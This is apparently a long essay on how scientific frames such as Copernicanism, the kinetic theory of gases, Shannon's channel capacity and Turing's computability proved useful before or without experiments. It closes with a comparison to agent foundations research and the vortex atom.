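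Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* disputes the common view that the two systems predicted equally well. It counts the comparisons Tycho recorded between 1564 and 1601. Copernicus came closer in 116 of 148 longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, but Ptolemy came closer in 84 of 132 of their latitudes and in 54 of 73 longitudes of the Sun. This is compatible with Gingerich's result, since two sets of tables can have the same maximum error but different typical errors. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because 13 of the 59 longitudes for Mars fall within a two-month period in 1591 and so are hardly independent. The improvement also may not come from moving the Earth, since Copernicus had re-estimated the orbits from more recent observations, and a follower of Ptolemy could have done the same.

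Gingerich cites the equal errors of the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems as evidence against Thomas Kuhn's claim that a technical crisis in Ptolemaic astronomy drove Copernicus to his new system. Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*, replies that Copernicus may have recognized that his system had more potential to reduce the errors later. The system did have that potential, but Griffiths has little direct evidence that Copernicus saw it.

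### Tycho's test

In the early 1580s Tycho noticed that the two systems gave different distances for Mars, and that he might be able to measure the difference. Mars is always farther away than the Sun in Ptolemy's system, but in Copernicus's it comes within about half the Sun's distance. A nearby object shifts slightly against the stars between evening and morning, so Tycho set out to measure the shift of Mars.

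Tycho had good reason to expect that the parallax of Mars would show whether Ptolemy or Copernicus was right. Astronomers of the time thought the Sun was about twenty times closer than it is, and Tycho took its parallax (the shift in its position when seen from the Earth's surface instead of the Earth's centre) to be 3′. Mars would then shift by at most 3′ if Ptolemy was right and by about 6′ if Copernicus was. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) puts the error in many of Tycho's star positions at around 1′, some twenty times smaller than his predecessors' errors. *A Kepler's note on secular inequalities* (2014) gives 2′ as more typical, which would still have been good enough. But the real shift of Mars is only about 0.3′, too small for any naked-eye instrument to detect.

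Tycho found no parallax for Mars in 1582. In 1585 he measured a negative parallax, which is impossible at any distance, and he suspected that the air was bending the light. He drew up tables to correct for this, and in 1587 his measurements matched the Copernican system. He wrote to several people that he had succeeded. Later he discovered that the match came from an error in the correction table he had used, and he stopped mentioning the result.

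Even a sound result would not have shown that the Earth moves. In the system Tycho preferred, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. All the bodies then keep the same relative positions as in Copernicus's system, apart from small differences in the orbits (lecture notes, Tufts University). According to Schuster (2020), Tycho's theory was the most successful of the three between 1600 and 1630.

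Tycho also had a strong argument against a moving Earth. If the Earth travels around the Sun, the stars should shift over the year, and he saw no such shift. Copernicans answered that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. But to the naked eye, a star of middling brightness looks about 1′ wide. If it shifts by less than 1′ while the Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other, the star must be wider than that orbit. Nobody knew then that the eye and the air produce the apparent width of a star.

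### Kepler's ellipses and what came after

Kepler joined Tycho in Prague in 1600 and began studying the orbit of Mars, but he soon suspected that the error lay in the account of the Earth's motion. Copernicus had let every planet except the Earth speed up and slow down, an exception he had carried over from Ptolemy's epicycles. Kepler believed that the Sun drove the planets, so he thought the Earth should also move faster when it was closer to the Sun. This required him to halve the distance between the Sun and the centre of the Earth's orbit.

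Kepler checked the idea by triangulation. Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is about 43 days short of two full circuits. Two observations of Mars made 687 days apart therefore give lines of sight to one point in space from two positions of the Earth. Kepler collected such pairs from Tycho's log books and used them to map the Earth's orbit. The correction cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5° to about half a degree.

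A circular orbit for Mars still left errors of 8′ as seen from the Sun. Kepler refused to ignore them because he knew Tycho's observations were usually good to 2′. Copernicus could not have distinguished errors of 8′ from measurement error in the observations available to him. In 1609 Kepler published an elliptical orbit with the Sun at one focus, and once he had made the Earth's orbit elliptical too, the largest errors in the predicted positions of Mars fell to about 2′.

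Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) notes that Kepler's orbits give comparable accuracy when built into Tycho's system, or even Ptolemy's, and Kepler knew this. The Sun-centred frame therefore does not by itself explain the success. It did give Kepler a reason to question the Earth's orbit, because only a moving Earth can have a varying speed, and it supported the triangulation. This resembles Feynman's point that equivalent theories suggest different guesses.

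Astronomers were slow to use the new tables, partly because the calculation was unpleasant. Finding a planet at a given time requires solving M = E − e sin E for E, where M is the angle the planet would have covered at constant speed, e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, and E fixes the planet's place on the ellipse. No finite formula gives E, so astronomers had to guess a value and correct it. Interest grew after Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the Sun in 1631 on the day Kepler had predicted, although the Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur's *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631* reports that the transit came nearly five hours early. By mid-century, several astronomers had published easier versions of the tables (Gingerich 2005).

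The choice between the systems needed other evidence. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's. Venus must therefore pass behind the Sun, which it does in the systems of Copernicus and Tycho but not in Ptolemy's. Isaac Newton's dynamics of 1687 made Tycho's arrangement physically implausible, because a massive Sun could not circle a much lighter Earth. In the 1720s James Bradley looked for the yearly shift in a star's position that Copernicus's system implied and found a different shift, which comes from the Earth's speed combining with the speed of light. Friedrich Bessel finally measured the implied shift in 1838. It was about a third of a second of arc, nearly two hundred times smaller than 1′.

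### Whether the early Copernicans were lucky

Kepler and Galileo both sided with Copernicus before 1600, without any of this evidence. Many historians conclude that they were right by luck. Crupi (2023) argues in *The case of early Copernicanism* that they had good reasons. The paper revives a defence by Elie Zahar and Imre Lakatos, who judged research programmes by the new facts they predict.

Crupi tests whether a theory lets people infer one known fact from another, independent one. For example, Mars sometimes appears at a right angle to the Sun. In the Copernican arrangement, this means Mars lies outside the Earth's orbit and so must appear to move backwards whenever it is opposite the Sun. The basic claims of Ptolemy's theory don't connect the two facts, so an astronomer has to adjust the epicycle to get the second. Crupi lists nine facts of this kind, all well known by 1543.

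The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius objected in 1581 that true conclusions can follow from false premises, so a clever enough person could always make a theory fit the facts. Crupi answers that cleverness can explain why a theory fits the facts, but not the links between them. I find this answer persuasive against Ptolemy.

The argument works less well against Tycho's system, which Crupi treats as a minor variant of Ptolemy's. If the system's basic claim is that all the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, the same nine facts follow, because the relative positions are the same. The early evidence therefore favoured the Sun as the centre of the planets' orbits much more than it favoured a moving Earth.

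### Gases as moving particles

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the pressure of air comes from countless tiny particles striking the walls of its container. In modern terms, take one particle of mass m bouncing at speed v between opposite walls of a cube with sides of length L. Each impact on a wall delivers momentum 2mv, and the particle returns after a time 2L/v, so the average force is mv²/L. Dividing by the wall's area gives a pressure of mv²/V, where V is the volume. For N particles moving in all directions, only a third of the total counts towards each pair of walls:

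PV = Nmv²/3

Bernoulli's frame implied that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure, as Robert Boyle had reported in 1662. But Newton had shown that motionless particles that repel each other would give the same law. Bernoulli's frame also implied that the particles move at a speed of √(3P/ρ), where P is the pressure of the gas and ρ is its density, or about 485 metres per second for air at 0°C. Nobody in 1738 could measure such a speed, so the number had no use.

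John Herapath, an English amateur, sent a similar theory to the Royal Society in 1820. Humphry Davy, who became the Society's president that November, was mainly responsible for its rejection, according to *The Royal Society's first rejection of the kinetic theory of gases (1821)*. The University of Maryland's *Neglected Pioneers* explains that Herapath mistakenly took temperature to be proportional to a particle's momentum, mv, when it is proportional to mv². Under his rule, mixing equal amounts of a gas at 300 and 400 degrees above absolute zero would give about 348 degrees instead of 350.

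John James Waterston, who was teaching in India, submitted a paper to the Royal Society in 1845. He correctly held that at the same temperature the particles of every gas have the same average mv². Oxygen molecules are sixteen times as heavy as hydrogen molecules, so they should move at a quarter of the speed, which agrees with how fast the two gases leak through small holes. One referee, Baden Powell, found the basic principle "very difficult to admit", and the other, John William Lubbock, called the paper "nothing but nonsense". MacTutor considers this harsh even for the time, since many scientists already accepted a connection between heat and mechanical energy. The Society printed only a short abstract. Lord Rayleigh later found the manuscript in its library and had it published in 1892, nine years after Waterston disappeared. The Royal Society's *Every cloud* (2023) quotes Rayleigh's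 view that the paper marked "an immense advance".

Neglect therefore partly explains Waterston's case, because an attentive reader in 1846 could have checked the leaking gases immediately. Referees could recommend a paper without believing its theory. In 1866 William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, recommended a paper on gases by James Clerk Maxwell although he thought its conclusion was wrong, according to the archive's summary in *Referee's report by William Thomson, 1st Baron Kelvin*. However, Maxwell was by then a well-known physicist, which Waterston never was.

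### The first surprising prediction

Rudolf Clausius revived the kinetic theory of gases in Germany in 1857. Critics soon objected that if molecules travel at hundreds of metres per second, the smell of dinner should cross a room almost instantly. Clausius replied in 1858 that molecules collide so often that each one travels only a tiny distance before changing direction.

Maxwell used this idea to calculate the friction inside a gas. When one layer of gas slides past another, molecules cross between them and carry momentum, which slows the faster layer. A denser gas has more molecules crossing between layers, but each travels a shorter distance between collisions, and the two effects cancel. Thin air should therefore slow a swinging disc as much as ordinary air does, over a wide range of pressures. Maxwell found this result startling when he published it in 1860, and the only experiment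 he knew of seemed to contradict it. He and Katherine Maxwell tested it at home in London with discs swinging in a sealed chamber, and the prediction held. In 1865 Josef Loschmidt used the theory to estimate the size of a molecule at about a millionth of a millimetre.

The kinetic theory's latency was thus about 120 years, from Bernoulli's book to Maxwell's prediction. Maxwell still thought the theory needed very strong evidence. In *Theory of Heat* he observed that molecules would have to move far faster than a railway train, even in bodies that look perfectly still under the best microscope.

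### The case against atoms

In the 1890s the physicist Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued that science could do without atoms. Mach accepted them as an aid to thought, like a mathematical device, but saw no reason to believe in them. Ostwald wanted to build physics and chemistry on energy instead.

Scientists who doubted atoms could point to thermodynamics, which deals with heat, work and temperature and makes no assumption about what matter consists of. Physicists had used it to predict how much pressure lowers the melting point of ice, and chemists used it to calculate how far compounds break up when heated. These results would hold even if matter were continuous.

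Atomic theory also seemed to contradict thermodynamics. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones and never back, but the laws of motion work equally well in reverse. If heat is only the motion of molecules, reversing every molecule's motion should send the heat back. Ludwig Boltzmann replied that such reversals are possible but extremely improbable. Nobody had observed even a small reversal, so a critic could fairly call this an assumption made to rescue the theory.

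The worst problem was specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount of a substance by one degree. A gas needs more heat at constant pressure than at constant volume, and according to kinetic theory the ratio of the two is 1 + 2/f, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can hold energy. If a molecule can only move in three directions, f is 3 and the ratio is 1.67. If it can also spin about three axes, f is 6 and the ratio is 1.33. The measured value for air is 1.40, and in 1860 Maxwell regarded the mismatch as fatal to the theory in that form. Boltzmann got 1.40 in 1876 by treating the molecules as rigid dumbbells, which spin about only two axes. But the light that gases give off showed that molecules also vibrate, and a single vibration lowers the ratio to 1.29. No adjustment within the theory could explain why the vibrations took up no heat.

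The critics were right that something was wrong. A vibrating molecule can take up energy only in fixed amounts, which for air at room temperature are mostly too large for collisions to supply. Physicists learned this from quantum theory after 1900 and could not have derived it from the kinetic theory of the 1890s.

On the evidence they had, Mach and Ostwald were reasonable to withhold belief in atoms, but advising people to stop working on them was harder to defend. Their claim that atoms added nothing usable was already false, since Maxwell's prediction had succeeded and chemists were using the spatial arrangement of atoms to work out how many forms a compound could have. They also had no comparable programme to offer. Max Planck, himself sceptical of atoms at the time, attacked Ostwald's energy-based physics as unsound in 1896.

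### Einstein and Perrin

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown had watched tiny particles from pollen jitter in water. Some later observers suspected that molecules were pushing them about, and tried to measure how fast they moved. The results made little sense. In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out what they should measure instead. A grain that gets random pushes wanders off slowly, and its typical displacement x in one direction grows with the square root of the time t:

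x = √(2Dt), with D = RT/(6πηaN)

R is the gas constant, T the temperature above absolute zero, η the viscosity of the liquid, a the grain's radius, and N the number of molecules in a standard amount of substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Einstein calculated that a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across in water would move about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in one second and 6 thousandths in a minute. The formula also explains why earlier attempts to measure a grain's speed failed. The apparent speed doubles if an observer checks the grain four times as often, so there was no definite speed to find.

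Everything in the formula except N was measurable, so researchers could calculate the number of molecules by tracking grains under a microscope. Einstein wrote that a failed prediction would be a weighty argument against the molecular theory of heat.

Jean Perrin began publishing his measurements in Paris in 1908. He prepared nearly equal-sized grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, and first used them as a miniature atmosphere. Air gets thinner with height because its molecules have weight, and grains suspended in water should thin out in the same way. In one experiment, Perrin counted the grains at four heights 0.03 millimetres apart and found them in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12, roughly halving with each step up. Air takes about 5.5 kilometres to thin out by half, so a grain, after allowing for the water's buoyancy, must weigh roughly 200 million times as much as a molecule of air.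 Perrin could work out the weight of a grain, and from that the weight of a molecule and Avogadro's number, N.

Perrin and his students also tracked the displacements of grains to test Einstein's formula directly. The different methods gave values of N between about 6.5 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³, compared with the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. Other researchers had reached similar figures from unrelated phenomena, such as the blue of the sky and the charge on ions. This agreement would be very hard to explain if atoms were only a convenient fiction. The jittering grains also provided the visible evidence Boltzmann had lacked, because a grain that moves upward by chance has turned a little of the water's heat into work. Ostwald announced in 1909 that he accepted atoms, but Mach, who died in 1916, apparently never fully accepted them.

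### Knowing what to look for

Both frames predicted effects that no one could yet measure. Copernicus's system implied a yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, which Bessel measured 295 years later. Bernoulli's theory of gases implied speeds for molecules, which Otto Stern first measured directly in 1920. Hamilton's and Minkowski's reformulations were equivalent to the theories they restated, so they gave their first readers no new effects to look for.

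Sometimes people lacked an instrument, and sometimes they did not know what to measure or why. Bessel needed a far better telescope than Galileo's, but people had watched Brown's jittering grains through good microscopes for decades before Einstein explained which quantity to measure. An earlier instrument maker could probably have built Maxwell's discs if anyone had known of a reason to.

Astronomers knew what to look for, but failing to find it was hard to interpret. Tycho could reasonably count the lack of an observed shift in the stars against Copernicus, and his test on Mars seemed well within his ability. Both judgements depended on sizes and distances he could not check, and his figure for the Sun's distance was too small by a factor of twenty.

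## Shannon and Turing: knowing what is possible before knowing how

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that engineers could send messages over a noisy line almost without errors, at a speed they could calculate. His proof gave no practical method, and engineers took about 45 years to get close to that speed. In 1936 Alan Turing had proved that no machine could do a job that some mathematicians hoped to mechanize. Both men worked out what was possible without building anything, and people still argue about how much Turing's work helped the people who built machines.

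### The capacity of a noisy channel

Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, and noise flips one in a hundred at random. The sender could transmit each digit three times, and the receiver could take a majority vote. About 3 digits in 10,000 would then come out wrong, but only 333 digits of the message would get through each second. With five copies, the error rate falls to about 1 in 100,000 and the speed to 200 digits a second. With this method, the speed approaches zero as the error rate does.

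In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon wrote that one would expect this, and then proved it wrong. This line has a capacity of 919 bits per second. At any speed below that, a suitable code can push the error rate as low as the sender likes, with no further loss of speed. Above it, no code can. (The noise costs 81 bits per second, although it flips only ten digits, because the receiver doesn't know which ten.)

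For a radio link or telephone line with random background noise, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Take a telephone line with 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Log₂(1,001) is about 9.97, so C is about 29,900 bits per second. Doubling the transmitter's power raises this only to about 32,900. For comparison, the telephone modems of 1994 sent up to 28,800 bits per second, according to Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, a history of the field by two people who worked in it.

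### A proof without a code

A code assigns a signal to each possible message. Shannon's argument is easiest to follow if someone picks the signals at random:

1. Take transmissions that last T seconds. Sending R bits per second means choosing among 2^(TR) messages. Give each one a signal picked at random from the 2^(TH) that the channel typically carries. For the line above, H is 1,000.
2. Noise blurs the signal, so whatever arrives could have come from about 2^(TE) different transmitted signals. Here E is the 81 bits per second that the noise costs.
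3. The receiver goes wrong only if a second signal among these candidates also stands for a message. The chance of that is about 2^(TR) × 2^(TE) / 2^(TH). Since C = H − E, this equals 2^(−T(C − R)).
4. If R is below C, this chance shrinks towards zero as T grows. It is an average over all the random codes, and at least one code must do as well as the average.

Shannon added that almost all of these codes are close to ideal. Good codes are therefore common, but nobody could use one, because the receiver has to compare what arrives with every possible signal. At 900 bits per second, a one-second block has 2^900 possible signals, or about 10^271. Shannon conceded that following the proof's method was "generally impractical". Apart from trivial cases, he knew of no explicit description of a code close to the ideal. He thought this was probably no accident, since such a code has to look random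 and it is hard to write down a rule for something that looks random.

The paper did include one small code that worked, by Shannon's colleague Richard Hamming. It sends four message digits in a block of seven and sets the other three so that certain groups of four digits each add up to an even number. To send 1011, the sender puts those digits in places 3, 5, 6 and 7. The rules then fill in the rest:

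- Places 4, 5, 6 and 7 must have an even sum, so place 4 is 0.
- Places 2, 3, 6 and 7 must have an even sum, so place 2 is 1.
- Places 1, 3, 5 and 7 must have an even sum, so place 1 is 0.

The block is 0110011. If noise flips the sixth digit, the receiver finds the first two sums odd and the third even. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is binary for six, the position of the error. The code reaches capacity on an artificial channel where noise never flips more than one digit in each block of seven. On a real channel, noise sometimes flips two, and the receiver then changes the wrong digit.

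### Forty-five years of closing the gap

Engineers measure the distance to Shannon's limit in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is about a factor of two in power and 10 dB is a factor of ten. The figures below come from Costello and Forney, except the gap for Golay's code, which I calculated from their numbers. Each scheme is compared with the limit for its own speed, at an error rate of about 1 bit in 100,000 (1 in a million for the last).

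| Scheme | Gap to the limit | Power used, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | 6 times |
| Golay's code, 1949 | about 7.2 dB | 5 times |
| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.2 times |
| Improved version of Gallager's codes, about 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

Marcel Golay's code corrects any three errors in a block of 23 digits. Coding theorists still admire it, but it did little to close the gap to Shannon's limit, partly because its blocks are so short. Its receivers also rounded every incoming voltage to 0 or 1 before decoding, which discarded the difference between a clear 1 and a doubtful one. With such rounding, the signal must be 2 to 3 dB stronger to achieve the same reliability.

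For two decades most of the field worked on algebraic codes like Golay's. Researchers tried to make every pair of signals in a code differ in as many places as possible, so that the receiver could always correct up to a certain number of errors. Some of these codes were very successful commercially, and every compact disc uses them. But maximizing this difference turned out to be the wrong goal for reaching Shannon's limit. Turbo codes later came within 0.7 dB of the limit, although some of their signals differ in rather few places.

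By 1971 some coding theorists were discouraged. At a workshop in Florida, Ned Weldon gave a talk remembered as the "coding is dead" talk, and showed a slide of rats penned up together to represent the field's isolation from reality. Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back, waved an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both men were partly right, since algebraic coding had reached diminishing returns and later chips made other kinds of coding practical.

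One of those other kinds, the low-density parity-check code, already existed. Robert Gallager had finished a doctoral thesis on it at MIT in 1960. In the resulting book, *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1963), he imagined an engineer's reaction to Shannon's theorem: "Splendid, but how does one build encoders and decoders that behave in this way". Gallager's codes use even-sum rules, like Hamming's code, but in very long blocks where each rule covers only a few digits. For example, each digit might belong to three rules and each rule cover six digits.

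The receiver works in rounds. In Gallager's simpler version, it flips the digits that belong to too many broken rules, then checks again. In the better version, it keeps a probability for each digit and revises it using the other digits in the same rules. The work per digit in each round doesn't depend on the block's length, so the receiver never has to search through 10^271 signals. Gallager tested this on an IBM 7090, but computer time was so scarce that he could only simulate very noisy channels, where errors were common enough to count.

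Hardly anyone followed up Gallager's work for thirty years. A company called Codex had his codes in its portfolio but never seriously considered building them. Costello and Forney explain the neglect in the 1960s and 1970s by the codes being far too complex for the available electronics, but they have no good explanation for why it lasted until the mid-1990s. Michael Tanner generalized the codes in 1981 and pointed out how well the decoding would suit integrated circuits, but people forgot that paper too.

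The breakthrough came from outside the field's mainstream. Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design in France, had read that a certain kind of decoder amplifies signal relative to noise, and wondered what would happen if he fed its output back in. In 1993 he, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented the turbo code in Geneva. It sends the message with two sets of check digits, one calculated from the message and the other from the same message in scrambled order. Two decoders, one for each set, take turns estimating how likely each digit is to be a 1, and each passes on only the information it has added. Some experts said that the inventors must have made a 3 dB error, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

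Researchers from physics and computer science then rediscovered Gallager's codes. MacKay and Neal (1996) reported that the codes performed almost as well as turbo codes. Other researchers found that the codes improve if some digits belong to many more rules than others, and worked out how to calculate the best mixture. Gallager had been too pessimistic in 1963 when he wrote that further mathematical analysis would probably be fruitless. The record of 0.04 dB came from a simulation with blocks of ten million digits. A mobile phone call would take about seven minutes to fill one, so practical systems use shorter blocks, which leave a larger gap to Shannon's limit.

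Shafi, Xu and colleagues report in *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) that low-density parity-check codes replaced turbo codes for data in 5G mobile networks. They also measured 5G cells in the field with strong signals and found that they performed close to the theoretical bound, after allowing for time and bandwidth that the system reserves for other purposes. For short control messages, 5G uses a newer family called polar codes. *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015) states that these provably reach the limit on a broad class of channels with little computation. In June 2026 the body that writes the mobile standards decided that 6G would largely reuse the 5G codes, according to Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* (2026). That seems sensible, since there is so little left to gain.

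### What was missing and what was there at once

After Shannon, engineers still needed a practical encoder, a practical decoder and hardware that could run it. Peter Elias largely solved the encoding problem in 1955 by showing that codes built from even-sum rules are on average as good as completely random ones. Gallager had a workable decoding method by 1960. After that, the main obstacle was the price of computing. Costello and Forney estimate that computing got about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006. The last part of the delay, perhaps ten or fifteen years, was due to neglect.

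Engineers who read Shannon in 1948 could immediately use the capacity formula to work out how much better a system could get, and they could stop trying to beat the limit. The later doubts about turbo codes depended on the same benchmark, because people had to know what was possible to call the result too good to be true. By the definitions used here, the latency was zero for a calculation and about 45 years for a device that came near the limit.

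The benchmark also gave people a reason to keep looking for better codes. In deep-space communication a fraction of a decibel was worth a great deal of money, and engineers knew how many decibels they could still gain. But the reason was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Shannon had not proved that any code near the limit could be decoded in a reasonable time, so someone who gave up in 1971 was not contradicting his theorem. Many researchers came to suspect that a code with enough structure to decode would always perform poorly.

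The proof also offered a clue about how to find practical codes. If random codes are good, a practical code should probably resemble a random one. Elias and Gallager pursued this idea, as did Gérard Battail, whose work inspired Berrou and Glavieux. Most of the field preferred algebra, perhaps because it offered definite problems that people could solve and publish.

*Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, an essay by an alignment researcher, describes another immediate benefit. Before Shannon, the design of a telephone cable depended on the details of speech. Afterwards, one team could maximize the bits per second a cable carried while another minimized the bits needed to encode speech, and Shannon's theorems guaranteed that splitting the work this way lost almost nothing. This is a plausible account of how a frame can help before it yields any device, but the engineering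 teams in the essay are imaginary, so it isn't evidence of how much Bell Labs gained in practice.

### Turing and Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method to decide whether any given statement in a standard system of logic is provable. This was the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. Mathematicians could have recognized such a method without defining "mechanical" exactly, but they needed an exact definition to prove that no such method exists.

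Turing began with a person calculating on squared paper and simplified this to a machine that reads one square of a tape at a time. The machine writes a symbol, moves one square and changes state, depending on the symbol it read and which of a finite number of internal states it is in. Turing argued that such machines can do any calculation a person can do by following fixed rules. He also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it.

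The impossibility proof is usually taught in a slightly later form. Suppose a machine H could determine whether any given machine will eventually stop. Someone could then build a machine D that reads a machine's description and uses H to determine whether that machine stops when it reads its own description. If it does, D runs forever. Otherwise, D stops. When D reads its own description, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, so H cannot exist.

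Turing's own version concerned whether a machine ever prints a particular symbol. He showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints that symbol. The method Hilbert wanted would therefore answer a question that no machine can answer, so it cannot exist. Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier, using a different definition of what can be computed.

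Turing's reframing was useful immediately for its intended purpose, since the definition and its first important result appeared in the same paper. Its value to people who wanted to build computers is much harder to judge. Turing gave the universal machine's instructions in full, which is more than Shannon could do for his codes, but they contain nothing about how to store a symbol electronically or find it again quickly.

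### Whether the first computers came from Turing's paper

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can change tasks without rewiring. The mathematician John von Neumann described one in 1945, in a draft report on EDVAC, a planned American machine. Turing's universal machine also reads its instructions from the tape it works on, and historians disagree about whether the stored-program idea came from it.

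The philosopher Jack Copeland is the best-known defender of Turing's influence. HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013) likewise argues that the fundamental conception was Turing's, though von Neumann wrote the first paper on how to put it into electronic form. Copeland's evidence includes von Neumann's later lectures, which praise the 1936 paper, and a letter from the physicist Stanley Frankel, who worked with von Neumann during the war. Frankel remembered von Neumann saying that the basic idea was Turing's, but Frankel wrote this down in 1972, almost thirty years later.

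*Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014), by the historian Thomas Haigh, distinguishes the origins of computer science from those of the computer. Daylight (2015) points out that several pioneers, including Howard Aiken, Konrad Zuse and EDVAC's engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, did not depend on Turing's universal machine. Daylight also finds it unclear whether anything of substance in von Neumann's draft report on the EDVAC came from Turing.

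Mark Priestley then found a document in the papers of von Neumann's colleague Herman Goldstine. Haigh announced it in *New evidence re von Neumann's view of Turing in 1945* (2020), and the two published a column about it. The document shows that von Neumann knew of the universal machine at the time and thought it "simple and neat". Haigh and Priestley still maintain that he didn't learn how to design a computer from the universal machine. Daylight responded that this is literally true but that a yes-or-no answer is too simple, partly because people never write down much of what they know about engineering.

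Part of the disagreement is about what Turing is supposed to have contributed. *Less is more in the Fifties* (2017) complains that people often treat the EDVAC design, the universal machine and the stored-program computer as the same thing. Knowing that one machine can do every calculation is a good reason to want a general-purpose computer, but it doesn't help anyone build a fast, reliable memory, which was among the hardest practical problems in 1945. I think there is fairly good evidence that Turing's paper encouraged von Neumann but only weak evidence that it shaped the EDVAC design. Eckert and Mauchly would probably have built something similar without the paper.

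Turing himself is the clearest link between the paper and hardware. At the end of 1945 he designed the Automatic Computing Engine for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* calls his report the first relatively complete specification of an electronic stored-program computer. But in the report Turing advised readers to consult von Neumann's draft as well.

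### The comparison with agent foundations

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, defends theory without experiments in *Agent foundations* (2025), partly by using the theory of computation as a precedent. Computation is the same whether people, gears or transistors carry it out, so once mathematicians had a good definition of it, they could make progress on important questions without checking against any physical machine. Altair expects a good definition of agents to allow the same kind of progress.

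In Altair's view, people in Charles Babbage's day, a century before Turing, could have worked out the theory without knowing anything about transistors, if they had thought the world depended on it. Archimedes probably couldn't have, because nothing in his experience would have pointed him to the idea of a computing machine. More recently, researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

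Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. One commenter thought Turing's practical work had instead grown out of his theory. Another recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had devised the theory to solve Hilbert's problem, and that it just happened to be useful to others later. Altair replied that the claim was only a tentative impression and welcomed the correction.

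Turing set out to answer a question in pure mathematics, and his paper may have been useful to engineers as a by-product. It is therefore not a precedent for deliberately building theory ahead of a technology, which is what Altair wants to do. Turing also had an advantage that agent foundations lacks, because Hilbert's problem was precise enough for other mathematicians to tell whether he had solved it. Altair's narrower point still holds, since Turing does not seem to have needed any experiments in 1936.

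A long critical comment objects to the choice of example, suggesting that computation may be almost unique in how neatly it can be formalized. People have tried and failed to formalize many other intuitive ideas, but nobody cites those as precedents. In the commenter's view, saying that agency is like computation therefore assumes what the research is supposed to find out. A more sympathetic reader made the related point that the study of agents might turn out to resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour.

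I think this objection is strong. By 1937 mathematicians had shown that Turing's definition, Church's and a third based on work by Kurt Gödel describe the same set of functions, although they look nothing alike. That was good evidence, available almost immediately, that the definitions had captured something real. Nothing similar has happened yet with agency, and Altair says that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to use.

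## Frames that led nowhere, and frames whose verdict changed

The frames described so far are a biased sample, because all of them eventually proved useful. Able physicists and mathematicians also spent years on the vortex atom, catastrophe theory and the S-matrix bootstrap, and most of their colleagues later abandoned all three, at least in their original form.

### Atoms as rings in a fluid

In the 1860s many chemists treated atoms as hard pieces of matter that never wear out. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called this a "monstrous assumption" in *On Vortex Atoms* (1867) because it assumed the permanence it was supposed to explain. He proposed instead that atoms are whirls in a frictionless fluid that fills all space.

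A smoke ring is roughly such a whirl, with air circulating around a thin, circular core. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that in a perfect fluid the core's cross-section multiplied by its speed of rotation never changes, so the whirl can neither fade nor start from nothing. If the ring stretches to twice its length, the core's cross-section halves and it spins twice as fast. Kelvin saw the connection with atoms in January 1867, when his friend Peter Guthrie Tait showed him smoke rings that bounced off each other and quivered like rubber.

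The theory was attractive because it might explain a lot from few assumptions. Bouncing rings might explain the elasticity of gases. A ring's core cannot pass through itself or another core, so a knotted ring stays knotted, and each element could be a different knot. Rings also vibrate at definite frequencies, which might explain why each element gives off its own colours of light when heated. James Clerk Maxwell particularly admired the lack of adjustable parts. The fluid had only inertia, constant density and perfect mobility, so nobody could add a new force whenever the theory didn't fit the facts. He called the mathematical difficulties enormous, "but the glory of surmounting them would be unique".

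Sodium was Kelvin's first test case. Its yellow light is a close pair of colours, and he thought the atom was probably two nearly equal vortex rings linked like a chain. Two months later he added a note that a single core might do as well. He had worked out the vibrations only for an infinitely long, straight vortex. A ripple with i crests around the edge of such a vortex travels round at (i − 1)/i of the vortex's rotation speed. With two crests, which make the cross-section oval, one vibration takes exactly as long as one rotation. Kelvin expected the yellow light to come from much slower vibrations of the whole ring. One vibration of that light takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so he inferred that the vortex rotates in far less time. He was using the spectrum to infer properties of the atom, and nobody ever managed to calculate the spectrum or weight of a real element from a vortex.

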